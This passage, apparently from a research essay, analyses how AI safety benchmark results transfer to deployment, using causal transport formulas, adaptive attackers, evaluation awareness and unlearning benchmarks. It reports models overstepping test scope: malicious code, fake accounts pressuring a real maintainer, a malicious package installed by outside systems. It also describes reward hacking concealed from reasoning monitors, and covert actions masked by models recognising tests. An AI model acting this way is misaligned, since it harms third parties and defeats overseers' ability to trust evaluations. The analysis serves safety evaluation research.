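- B: 6% × (1 − p) + 12% × p

| Share of agent tasks | Method A | Method B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.9% | 6.3% | A |
| 12.5% | 6.75% | 6.75% | Neither |
| 40% | 17.2% | 8.4% | B |

The ranking reverses although neither method changes its behaviour on any kind of task. A developer can choose B knowing only that agent tasks will make up more than an eighth of the total. Williams and colleagues apply the same idea without a formula. Their simulation replays past conversations, so each kind of request appears about as often as it did in real use.

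The formula fails if Z is only a proxy for whatever causes the failures. Suppose the methods fail because the model reads text from outside sources, such as web pages, and being an agent makes no difference in itself. A fails on 78% of tasks with outside text and 2% of tasks without it, while B fails on 18% and 6%. Chats never involve outside text. Half of the benchmark's agent tasks do, which gives the failure rates of 40% and 12%. In the product, only a tenth of agent tasks involve outside text, so A fails on 9.6% of them and B on 7.2%. With 40% agent tasks, A's overall failure rate is 5.0% and B's is 6.5%. The formula would have predicted 17.2% and 8.4%, leading the developer to choose B, the worse method for the product.

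Pearl and Bareinboim derive what happens in such cases. If C is the real cause and Z is only a sign of it, then:

P*(y | do(m), z) = Σ_c P(y | do(m), c) P*(c | z)

The failure rate for agent tasks therefore depends on how often they involve outside text, which can differ between the benchmark and deployment. The remedy is to record whether each task involves outside text and reweight by that instead.

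Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, measured the effect of this mistake using real data with simulated changes. Their model predicts which subscribers will leave a music streaming service, partly from their recorded activity. The researchers estimated its F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, by reweighting older data to match new activity levels. When the simulated users really were less active, the estimate was off by 0.01, compared with 0.12 for assuming no change. In another test, a database fault recorded zero activity for a random half of users. Reweighting then made the estimate worse, with an error of 0.16 compared with 0.09 for assuming no change. Recorded activity fell in both tests, but after the fault it no longer reliably reflected actual activity.

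Even with the right variables, a developer may have only summary figures about deployment, perhaps because a customer cannot share its logs. *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (Sheng, Sun and Huang, 2026) studies entropy balancing, a method that can use such figures. It weights the benchmark cases so that their weighted averages match the customer's figures, while keeping the weights as equal as possible. With enough data, it gives the right answer if either the outcome or the logarithm of the ratio between deployment and benchmark frequencies is a linear function of the summarised features.

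Combinations of features can violate both conditions. Suppose that 40% of a customer's requests use tools and 30% are not in English, and that a safety method fails on 30% of requests with both features and on 2% of all others. If the benchmark has equal numbers of all four combinations, entropy balancing gives 12% of the weight to requests with both features and predicts a failure rate of 5.4%. But given the customer's figures, requests with both features could make up anywhere from zero to 30% of the total, so the true failure rate could be anywhere from 2% to 10.4%. Sheng and colleagues propose a more flexible method, but the analyst still has to choose the right form for the ratio of frequencies. In this example, it would be easier to ask the customer how many requests have both features.

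### Missing cases and bounds

Reweighting also requires *overlap*, which means that every kind of case found in deployment also occurs in the benchmark. If the developer had tested A and B only on chats, the formula would be missing a failure rate for agent tasks. A benchmark with a handful of agent tasks would have overlap, but its estimates would be imprecise.

Without agent data, the developer knows only that each method fails on between 0% and 100% of agent tasks. If these tasks make up 40% of deployment, A's overall failure rate is between 1.2% and 41.2% and B's is between 3.6% and 43.6%, so either method could be better. Testing more chats would give a more precise estimate of each method's failure rate on chats (2% for A and 6% for B), but it would not help to rank the methods overall.

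If the missing cases are rare enough, they can't change the ranking. If 3% of cases are agent tasks, A's rate is at most 4.9% and B's is at least 5.8%, so A is better even if it fails on every agent task and B fails on none. The same is true for any share below about 3.8%. At 5% the two ranges overlap, so we can't be sure from the chat data alone that A is better.

Extra assumptions can narrow the possibilities. Pearl and Bareinboim's tests allow for the worst case, in which any variable may change the effect of any other. Pearl and Bareinboim note that more results transport if the analyst can rule out some of these interactions. But a wrong assumption can lead to the wrong choice. If the method and the type of task were assumed to contribute to failures additively, A's lead of four percentage points on chats would hold on agent tasks too, and A would be better at any mix, whereas in the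 example A does 28 points worse than B on agent tasks. Encarnación and colleagues' reversal is a reason to doubt additivity in practice. A small test on agent tasks would be a better guide. If agent tasks make up 40% of the mix, the test only has to show whether A does more than six points worse than B on them.

Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, calculate bounds for more complicated diagrams. They call a quantity, such as a classifier's error rate in the target setting, *partially transportable* if the source data and the selection diagram put an upper limit on it. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) uses the term for a causal effect whose lower and upper limits exclude some values between 0 and 1. By that definition, A's failure rate is partially transportable even without agent data, but the range from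 1.2% to 41.2% is too wide to be very useful.

The calculation works because variables that take only a few values can respond to one another in only a few ways. If X and Y are each 0 or 1, then Y is either always 0, always 1, equal to X, or the opposite of X. An entire causal model reduces to the proportions of these response types. The proportions for a mechanism without a difference node must be the same in both settings, and the source data restrict them further. The researchers then search for the permitted proportions that make the target error as large as possible.

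Jalaldoust and colleagues also give an artificial example of a ranking reversal. Three classifiers predict a label Y, which depends on ten recorded causes and one hidden factor.

| What the classifier uses | Error in source 1 | Error in source 2 | Error in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten causes and W, a noisy copy of the hidden factor | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The ten causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
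| A consequence of Y | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The classifier that uses W performs best in both sources and worst in the target, where W matches the hidden factor only half the time. Testing on a second benchmark helps little if it shares the feature that makes a method look good. The example also counts against the common rule of thumb that a predictor should use only the causes of what it predicts. The classifier that follows this rule has a stable error rate, but the one that uses a consequence of Y does much better because that consequence arises in the same way everywhere.

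A cautious developer who has only bounds might choose the option with the best worst case, and Jalaldoust and colleagues provide an algorithm that searches for such a predictor. The worst-case failure rates are 41.2% for method A and 43.6% for method B, so this rule favours A, but only because A did better on chats. With no information about agent tasks, the worst case for both methods is a 100% failure rate on them. The rule becomes useful only when the diagram or other data put different limits on the two methods' failure rates on agent tasks.

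Another study may supply the missing data. Pearl criticises the usual way of combining studies, a weighted average of their results, as "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas". Suppose that one team tests A and B on chats and another tests them on agent tasks. An equal average of the two studies gives A a failure rate of 21% and B one of 9%, which would wrongly favour B for a product whose tasks are 95% chats and 5% agent tasks. Weighting each team's failure rates by the product's own mix gives the correct rates, 3.9% for A and 6.3% for B. This works only if each team's tasks resemble the product's tasks of the same type in everything that affects failure.

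### Surrogate outcomes and the recursive test

Reweighting by the mix of requests is not enough if the model responds differently in deployment, which puts a difference node at W. Blocking the path from W to harm requires holding W fixed. Corollary 1 does not allow this because the method influences W, but Pearl and Bareinboim's Theorem 3 does. The developer finds an S-admissible set, which may include variables that the method influences, and then checks whether the method's effect on that set is itself transportable. This check can use any of the tests, including Theorem 3 again. Each round moves the problem closer to M, so the process must end.

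The theorem is especially useful for surrogate outcomes. Harm is slow and expensive to observe, whereas a developer can count refusals immediately. Khan and Hadfield-Menell note that AI companies routinely cite benchmark results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models, as evidence of robustness to harmful requests. To get from refusals to harm, the developer can use this formula:

P*(y | do(m)) = Σ_w P(y | do(m), w) P*(w | m)

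The first term, the rate of harm after each kind of response, comes from an experiment that followed users long enough to observe harm. The second term, how often the deployed model gives each kind of response, comes from logs. The formula holds only if W is S-admissible and no unrecorded factor influences both who gets the method and how the model responds.

Suppose harm follows 1% of refusals and 60% of the replies in which the model complies. If the model refuses 95% of harmful requests on the benchmark, the overall rate of harm is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 60%, or about 4%. If refusals fall to 50% in deployment, the rate rises to 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 60%, or 30.5%. The developer can calculate this without observing any harm in deployment.

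The two rates of harm have to be the same in deployment as on the benchmark, and they might differ for several reasons. One is an unrecorded influence on both the response and the harm, such as the pressure A. On the benchmark, perhaps only very determined users get the model to comply, and 60% of them go on to cause harm. If the deployed model also gives in to mild pressure, many of the replies will go to people who are merely curious, and 60% will be too high an estimate. The developer would have to record the pressure and do the calculation separately for each level.

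A refusal may also prevent less harm in deployment. Suppose that the 1% is an average. After a refusal, users who give up never cause harm and users who rephrase the request cause harm 20% of the time, but the testers rephrased only 5% of the time. If real users rephrase 40% of the time, harm follows 8% of refusals. The overall rate of harm is then 10.6%, even if the model still refuses 95% of harmful requests. A dashboard that tracked only refusals would show no change. If the developer records rephrasing as a further variable T, a second round of Theorem 3 corrects the estimate:

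P*(y | do(m)) = Σ_w Σ_t P(y | do(m), w, t) P*(t | w) P*(w | m)

This assumes that people who rephrase are equally likely to cause harm in both settings, and that the method affects rephrasing only through the model's response.

The relationship can break down altogether if training acts on the surrogate directly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are shortcuts that earn a high score in training without doing the task as intended. A developer who reads the model's reasoning could treat mentions of hacking as a surrogate for hacking itself.

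Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks grew as fast as the features associated with them, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. Someone who judged the training by the model's reasoning would have concluded that it was working.

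A refusal can prevent harm because it withholds information, but a mention of a shortcut is more like a symptom, so training can remove the mention and leave the shortcut. Google also examined a comparable run after removing the thoughts from view, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty, rather than training in general, suppressed them. The penalised run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Dragan and Popa use the result to illustrate why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Refusal training could fail similarly if graders reward the wording of a refusal, since a model might learn to apologise and then answer anyway.

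### The complete algorithm

Theorem 3 misses some effects that are transportable. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives an algorithm that finds them all. It divides the problem into smaller parts, keeping together variables that share hidden causes, and checks whether each part is directly or trivially transportable. If every part passes either check, the algorithm combines the results into a transport formula. If any part fails both, no formula exists without further assumptions.

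The smallest diagram in which transport is impossible has a treatment X, an outcome Y, a hidden factor that influences both, and a difference node at Y. Bareinboim and Pearl prove the impossibility with two causal models that agree on all the available data, so more data of the same kinds could not distinguish between them. In both models, Y never occurs in passive observations of the source setting, occurs half the time in experiments there, and always occurs in passive observations of the target setting. But if everyone in the target received the treatment, Y would occur half the time in one model and always in the other.

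A safety team could face this problem if the company used a risk score the team could not see to decide which accounts got a method, and if harmful replies led to harm at a different rate in deployment than on the benchmark. A difference node at W rather than at harm also causes the problem if a hidden factor influences both who gets the method and how the model responds. The team could solve the problem by obtaining the risk score or by assigning the method at random to some accounts.

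The formulas can also show which measurements are unnecessary. For one of Pearl and Bareinboim's larger diagrams, the transport formula leaves out two variables and requires only two quantities from the target setting. A team that drew its diagram before designing a pilot could avoid collecting data that would not affect the answer.

### Uses in AI and the problem of the unknown graph

Researchers have applied this theory to AI systems mainly outside safety training. Jalaldoust and colleagues use it to bound the errors of classifiers in new settings. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* applies it to bandit problems, in which a program repeatedly chooses among actions and learns from the rewards. Leest and colleagues use a related approach to monitor deployed prediction models, distinguishing changes in the population from faults in how software records it. None of the three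 evaluates refusal training or unlearning. Williams and colleagues study the safety of language models, but they replay real conversations instead of deriving a formula from a selection diagram.

One reason for the gap may be that all the tests start from a diagram, and nobody knows the true diagram for a language model and its users. Pearl and Bareinboim accept that their method requires enough background knowledge to say where two settings may differ, but argue that any principled use of observational data requires similar knowledge. They also say the analysis is still needed to determine which knowledge matters and how much a conclusion depends on it.

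The reply is a convincing argument against ignoring the diagram, since a developer who applies a benchmark ranking without any analysis still assumes that no difference between the settings changes which method is better. But it does not provide the missing knowledge. Bareinboim and Pearl suggest that algorithms might infer diagrams from data. This can help with some arrows but cannot settle every case, since age and language skill could produce identical data and still require different formulas.

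AI developers have some advantages over epidemiologists. They build much of the system themselves, so they know, for example, whether the grader sees anything besides the request and the reply. They can also run the same model on the same request as often as they like. They know least about two parts of the diagram, the users and the inside of the model. For the inside of the model, they may have to argue from what they understand of its mechanism.

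They can also test some of their assumptions. In the six-variable model, the method affects harm only through the response. If two models give identical refusals to the same requests under the same pressure, but one model's refusals lead to more harm, the diagram is wrong. That model may have carried out part of a task before it refused, and the record of its response may have left this out.

A developer who is still unsure which diagram is correct can draw several plausible ones and do the calculation for each. In the pilot with paying and free accounts, the two diagrams gave forecasts of 4% and 2.8%. With a release limit of 3%, the developer would need to know which diagram was correct, but with a limit of 5% they could release the model without knowing, because both forecasts are below the limit.

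## When attackers, users or the model respond to the method or the test

Reweighting assumes that the mix of cases in deployment stays the same whichever method the developer releases, but many safety methods will change that mix. Attackers will try another trick when a new defence blocks their usual one, and users who trust a model more may give it riskier work.

In the six-variable diagram, the benchmark's testers fixed the attacks in advance, so the pressure A did not depend on the method M. In deployment, an arrow runs from M to A. If nothing else differs, the harm rate for a given request Z under a given pressure is still the same in both settings, but the developer needs new weights to average those rates:

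P*(y | do(m)) = Σ_z Σ_a P(y | do(m), z, a) P*(a | do(m), z) P*(z)

The benchmark supplies the first term, and past logs can supply the last one if the method doesn't change what people ask for. The middle term is how often people would apply each kind of pressure if the developer released method m, and nobody has observed this before the release. Logs show only how people attack the current model, so a developer who uses them for this term is assuming that attackers won't react to the method. Pearl and Bareinboim's recursive test can't resolve the middle term either, because the effect of M on A differs between the settings and the developer can estimate it from deployment only after deploying the method.

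### The Lucas critique and performative prediction

The economist Robert Lucas described this problem in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). He objected that economists forecast the effects of new policies using relationships estimated under old ones, even though those relationships depend on people's expectations, which change with the policy. Suppose unemployment has tended to fall when inflation rose unexpectedly, because firms mistook a general rise in prices for extra demand for their own products. A government that kept inflation high on purpose would soon lose this benefit, because firms would learn to expect the inflation.

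The usual remedy is to base forecasts on people's aims and constraints, because a policy is less likely to change these than to change their habits. Attackers' aims and constraints include what they want from the model, how much time and skill they have, and what they can find out about the defence.

Machine learning researchers study similar problems under the name *performative prediction*, in which deploying a model changes the data it then receives. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a route planner whose fastest route becomes congested because so many drivers follow its advice. The survey also counts adversarial attacks as performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (2023) credits Perdomo and colleagues with founding the field in 2020, but presents results from the 1950s by Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon as its starting point.

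*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats deploying a model as an intervention in Pearl's sense, which is why the missing term in the formula contains do(m). It studies a case where people react only to a model's predictions. If attackers similarly reacted only to whether the model had refused their last message, a safety team could use existing logs of what people do after a refusal and after an answer to predict how they would react to a model that refused more often. This assumption fails for attackers who read about the new defence or study the model's weights.

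### Two defences and an attacker who chooses

Suppose that a developer can choose between two defences, and that there are two known attacks.

| | Failures against attack 1 | Failures against attack 2 | Failures if attackers choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 5% | 70% | 70% |
| Defence B | 15% | 25% | 25% |

Defence A does better than B on a benchmark made up of attack 1. But attackers who can try both attacks will settle on attack 2 against either defence, and B is then much better. As with the chats and agent tasks, the ranking depends on the mix, but here the developer can't look up the mix of attacks in advance, because it depends on which defence they pick. Researchers have measured drops in performance against adaptive attackers for both language models and image classifiers.

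A developer who releases a defence, watches the logs and switches whenever another defence would handle the new attacks better can at times have a higher failure rate than if they had kept the same defence. Suppose there is also a defence C, which fails on 22% of attack 1 and 10% of attack 2. Attackers facing C use attack 1, and the developer sees from the logs that A would handle it better. The developer switches to A, attackers move to attack 2, and now C looks best. The developer could alternate between the two forever, with a failure rate of 70% whenever attackers have caught up with A. Keeping C would have held the rate to at most 22%.

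Research on performative prediction calls a model *performatively stable* if it is the best choice for the data that its own deployment produces. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model would do better when each is judged on the data its own deployment produces. C is optimal among the three defences, but none of them is stable. According to *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025), most papers look for stable models because finding optimal ones requires much stricter assumptions. For safety, a developer usually wants the optimal model.

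### When to plan for the worst case

The last column of the table gives a worst-case bound, the highest failure rate over all the attacks on the list. This is the right measure if attackers can easily try attacks, see which ones work and share them. It matters most when a single success does most of the damage, as when someone posts dangerous instructions online. Even B's 25% then understates the risk, because it is the failure rate for one attempt. If attempts succeed independently, an attacker who tries ten times has a 94% chance of getting past B, so the choice between A and B hardly matters.

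The worst-case failure rate is too pessimistic if few attackers can use the attack that produces it. Suppose attack 2 takes rare expertise and makes up only 10% of attempts. A then fails on 11.5% of attempts and B on 16%, so a developer who planned for the worst case would choose B, which fails more often. A fails less often than B as long as attack 2 makes up less than about 18% of attempts. But even at 10%, B leads to about half as much harm as A if the experts do ten times as much harm per success as other attackers. And if one expert turns attack 2 into a tool that anyone can use, its share could pass 18% within days.

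Ordinary users aren't trying to make the model fail, so it is more useful to estimate how they will respond than to assume the worst. Suppose a safety method cuts an agent's dangerous mistakes from 2% of tasks to 1%. Users currently check the agent's work, so only 10% of mistakes cause harm. If the improvement leads them to stop checking and 30% of mistakes then cause harm, the rate of harm rises from 0.2% of tasks to 0.3%. Assuming that every mistake causes harm would give a safe but not very informative upper bound of 1%. A pilot would give a better estimate if it ran long enough for users' habits to change.

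A worst-case bound also covers only the attacks on the list. If someone discovers a third attack that succeeds 10% of the time against A and 90% against B, the worst-case success rates become 70% for A and 90% for B, and A is the better choice again. This is the same problem of missing cases described in the previous section, but here attackers are looking for those cases. A mathematical proof can cover every attack of a defined kind, such as all changes to an image below a certain size, but attackers can use other kinds. Without a proof or some other limit on what attackers can do, the only bound that covers unknown attacks is 100%.

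### Evaluation awareness as a difference between settings

The model may also respond to being tested. To represent evaluation awareness, a developer can add a variable E to the diagram, equal to 1 if the model believes that it is in a test and 0 otherwise. An arrow runs from E to the response W, and a difference node points at E. Leaving out the request and the pressure to keep the formula short, the deployed model's responses are:

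P*(w | do(m)) = Σ_e P(w | do(m), e) P*(e | do(m))

Reweighting for E is much harder than reweighting for the kind of request. Testers can add tools to a benchmark or lengthen its conversations, but to change E they can only remove clues that the model is being tested, and they can't directly observe whether that worked. A model's written reasoning and its answers to questions are evidence about E, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. If it recognises every test, there is no overlap, and the benchmark contains no information about how the model behaves when E = 0.

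The method can also change E, just as a defence can change the attacks. Suppose two models each misbehave in 20% of runs when they believe a situation is real and in 1% when they believe it is a test. The older model recognises 10% of tests and misbehaves in 18.1% of test runs, while the newer one recognises 90% and misbehaves in 2.9%. If both believe deployment is real, both will misbehave in 20% of runs there, even though the newer model looks six times as safe in testing.

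If testers know roughly how often a model recognises the test, they can calculate how much the score could understate its misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves in a share r of all runs and recognises the test in a share e, it misbehaves in at most r/(1 − e) of the runs where it doesn't recognise the test. A model that misbehaves in 0.3% of all runs could therefore misbehave in up to 3% of those runs if it recognises the test 90% of the time, and in up to 30% if it recognises the test 99% of the time.

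A single variable is still too simple, because two beliefs can have opposite effects on a model's behavior. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better than usual, so the test understates the risk. But if it believes its surroundings are simulated, it may conclude that nobody can get hurt and behave worse, in which case the test overstates the risk.

### Replays of the 2026 incidents

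In the summer of 2026, several models acted on the real internet while stating that they were in a simulation. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes one case from July. AISI was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 and had deliberately left internet access on. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI reports no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model acted beyond the scope of the test in nine of its 43 runs.

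Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas". To find out whether it attacked them because it believed they weren't real, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident with added information. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary and continues from that. The AISI researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another model simulating the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

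With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more than half the time that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in all 25 replays that included all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked.

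Asking a model whether an action is harmful would be an easy safety benchmark to run, but these results suggest that good answers are a poor guide to how a model behaves. The size of the gap between answers and behaviour depends on the question, and when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models. The replays also begin with an attack already under way, so they measure how readily a model stops an attack and can't show how readily it would start one.

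Anthropic had published similar experiments on four other incidents in September, in *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (2026). In those incidents, the test instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it on. In one of them, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to this plan. Adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that it was real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. The model abandoned the original plan only when a line stated outright that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

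Mythos 5 may have used its stated belief in a simulation to justify its actions, rather than acting because of it. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and note that every clearly invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Alternatively, the model may have acted on its beliefs, and the weaker signs left it room for doubt. The plain statement worked, which supports this reading, but in AISI's replays, plain statements did not stop the attack.

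Timing may explain the difference. When Anthropic reminded the model which systems were in scope, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier. AISI's clarifications were in a summary at the start of a replay that could last 50 turns. A benchmark that gives an instruction and checks the next action could therefore greatly overstate how well the instruction works during long tasks.

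If Mythos 5 acts much the same whether or not it says the world is real, its misbehaviour in simulated tests is better evidence about deployment than its talk of simulations would suggest. This reasoning may not apply to other models. In another of the incidents, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that it recognised as real but assumed was part of the exercise. In replays, adding evidence that the company was real lowered the rate at which the model acted against it only from 69% to 67%, while a notice that access was not permitted lowered it to 23%. A tester of Opus 4.7 would therefore need to give the model the same signs of permission in the test as in deployment, and correcting for its belief in a simulation would achieve little.

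### Whether newer models are safer or more aware

Both organisations also built simulated tests to see how common the behaviour is. AISI wrote 100 scenarios in which a model works on a hacking exercise and can attack an unrelated third party. Anthropic built exercises whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Four models took both tests.

| Model | Delivered malicious code in AISI's test | Took any severely harmful action in Anthropic's test |
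|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

Mythos 5 did worst on both tests, and the two newest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did better. The rates differ greatly between the tests, partly because Anthropic included faking an identity in its count. Opus 4.8 delivered malicious code in 8% of AISI's runs and faked an identity in 27%, which is much closer to Anthropic's 39%. Anthropic also warns that its rates are probably inflated, because the model running the test tried to provoke misbehaviour.

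The improvement after Mythos 5 may be because the newer models are better aligned or because they are better at noticing tests. In AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, although it identified the purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. The newer Anthropic models suspected a test much more often, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to alignment.

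Opus 5.5 delivered no malicious code in 300 runs, which would normally support the claim that it does so less than 1% of the time. But if it recognised the test in 90% of those runs, only the other 30 would be evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and they would only support an upper limit of about 10%.

Identical scores can have different causes. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 delivered malicious code, but in their written reasoning, GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5's score is therefore more likely to get worse where attacking is easier.

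GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, might behave better with real tool results than it did in the test. It delivered malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% of runs it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence when a model mentions a simulation, partly because models sometimes make the same claim in real use. OpenAI found such claims in 0.76% of its internal traffic. The recommendation seems sensible for a decision about release, since in the July incident the model was wrong about the simulation and the maintainer was real. But it does not make 32% a good forecast of how often the model would deliver malicious code in deployment.

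Anthropic has some evidence that training accounts for part of the improvement. It made two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which had practised on tasks that rewarded it for giving up when there was no legitimate solution. The version without this practice did slightly worse on Anthropic's alignment tests at the time, but within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks that removing the practice tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. Its tests had never included a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and conflicting evidence about whether it was real.

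In a later experiment, Anthropic resumed training Mythos 5 from a midpoint in its original training, using a wider range of these tasks. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released version. Both models started from the same point, so the change in training likely caused the difference. But the scores come from simulated scenarios, so the extra tasks could have helped partly by making the model more likely to treat a scenario as a possible test.

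### Training against covert actions

Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had run into the same difficulty in September 2025. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, they trained models to reason before acting about written principles against covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to a task. Across 26 tests that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%.

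The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were being evaluated. The researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions and that unawareness increased them, so they could not rule out that awareness had caused part of the fall in covert actions.

Better recognition of tests is unlikely to have caused all of the fall in o3's average rate of covert actions, from 13% before training to 0.4% after. If training had changed only how often o3 recognised a test, and not what it did when it believed a situation was real, it would still act covertly in at least 13% of the situations it believed were real. To reach 0.4% overall, the trained model would then have to recognise at least 97% of the tests.

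A smaller effect of awareness is easier to believe and would still matter. If the trained model recognised 90% of the tests, its rate of covert actions in the other 10% could be as high as 4%. The training would still have removed at least two thirds of covert actions in situations the model believed were real, which is a good reason to use it. But a developer who required a rate below 1% in deployment could not rely on the score of 0.4%.

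## Unlearning: what happens when questions, access or tools change

Researchers have retested unlearning methods after changing the questions, giving attackers the model's weights, or giving the model tools. Scores usually got worse. But whether the ranking changed matters more to a developer choosing between two methods, and a drop in both scores is easy to mistake for a reversed ranking.

### How TOFU and WMDP score forgetting

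Many of the original results come from two benchmarks, TOFU and WMDP. *Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 31% used at least one of them.

TOFU tests whether a model can forget facts that researchers have just taught it. They fine-tune the model on 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors, then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. They also train a second model on only the remaining authors to show what perfect forgetting would look like.

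TOFU's forget-quality score compares the two models. For each question about a forgotten author, the tester calculates a truth ratio, which compares the probabilities a model gives to right and wrong answers. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then finds the largest gap between the two models' distributions of truth ratios. If 60% of one model's ratios are below 0.5 but only 35% of the other's are, the gap at that point is 25 percentage points. A high p-value means the test found no clear difference between the models.

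With few questions, the test can miss a large difference. The 1% task has 40 questions, so at the usual 5% threshold the test detects only gaps of about 30 points or more. The 10% task has 400 questions, and a gap of about 10 points is enough.

WMDP tests knowledge of biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that models acquired in pretraining, so testers rarely have a model retrained without that knowledge for comparison. Instead, they compare accuracy with blind guessing. They look for side effects on MMLU, but its average can hide damage to a single subject. In figures that Thaker and colleagues quote, RMU lowered the average only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but accuracy on virology fell from 52.4% to 25.9%. It is unclear whether this drop is damage or successful forgetting, because a model that knew nothing about dangerous viruses might well do worse on ordinary virology.

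A score can also be a poor guide to what a model knows. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested the scores on small models whose training they controlled. Thirty models were trained on the facts about certain TOFU authors, in various formats, and thirty were not. One common score, ROUGE, measures how much a model's reply overlaps in wording with the correct answer. In a random pair with one model from each group, the model trained on the facts had the higher ROUGE score about 79% of the time. ROUGE misranks some pairs because a reply can match parts of the correct sentence that don't contain the fact.

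ROUGE also failed to detect knowledge that survived unlearning. When the researchers retrained unlearned models on the forgotten facts, many regained them faster than a model that had never seen those facts. In the six-variable diagram, this is a weakness in L, the recorded score, and it exists before the setting changes.

### Changing the questions

Thaker and colleagues looked for ordinary questions that would undo the reported results. They allowed only coherent English questions on the benchmark's topic, without jailbreaks or access to the model's weights.

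Each TOFU question is about one author. The researchers joined questions in pairs, one about an author the model should have forgotten and one about an author it should still know. They then scored the second answer for three unlearning methods:

- *Gradient ascent* runs training in reverse on the forget set, making the correct answers less probable.
- *Preference optimisation* trains the model to prefer a refusal over the correct answer.
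- *ECO*, short for Embedding-Corrupted Prompts, leaves the weights alone. A classifier flags questions about forgotten subjects, and ECO corrupts the numbers that represent the flagged prompt.

On single questions, preference optimisation and ECO preserved more of the retained knowledge than gradient ascent. On pairs of questions, gradient ascent scored about the same, but the other two methods did much worse because they tended to treat the whole prompt as forbidden and refuse. A benchmark of single questions therefore overstates their lead for users who mix subjects in one message. This is weaker evidence that the ranking reverses, because a lead can shrink without disappearing.

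The difference node here points at Z, the kind of request. The developer can't correct for this difference by reweighting, because TOFU has no mixed questions, so overlap fails.

A single term can also lower an unlearned model's accuracy. The researchers took the MMLU questions that WMDP uses as its retain set and replaced one wrong option in each, chosen at random, with "SARS-CoV-2". The original model's accuracy generally rose, presumably because the new option was easy to rule out, but the RMU model's accuracy fell by 28 percentage points, to nearly the rate of guessing. One term from the unwanted subject seems to be enough to make RMU disrupt the model's activations. A version of RMU with extra adversarial training, meant to make it more robust, did worse than guessing in every category.

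Benchmark questions can also share a pattern that real questions lack. In TOFU, almost every question or its answer contains the author's full name. The researchers wrote a filter that searched for these names and replaced the reply with a refusal whenever it found one. On the 10% task, it refused 99.7% of the forget questions and left every retained answer intact. It missed only one question, where both the question and the answer gave just a surname, but real users would often leave out the full name. The filter would not pass TOFU's forget-quality test, since a fixed refusal does not resemble the answers of a retrained model. The result is therefore stronger evidence against measuring unlearning by refusals alone than against TOFU's design.

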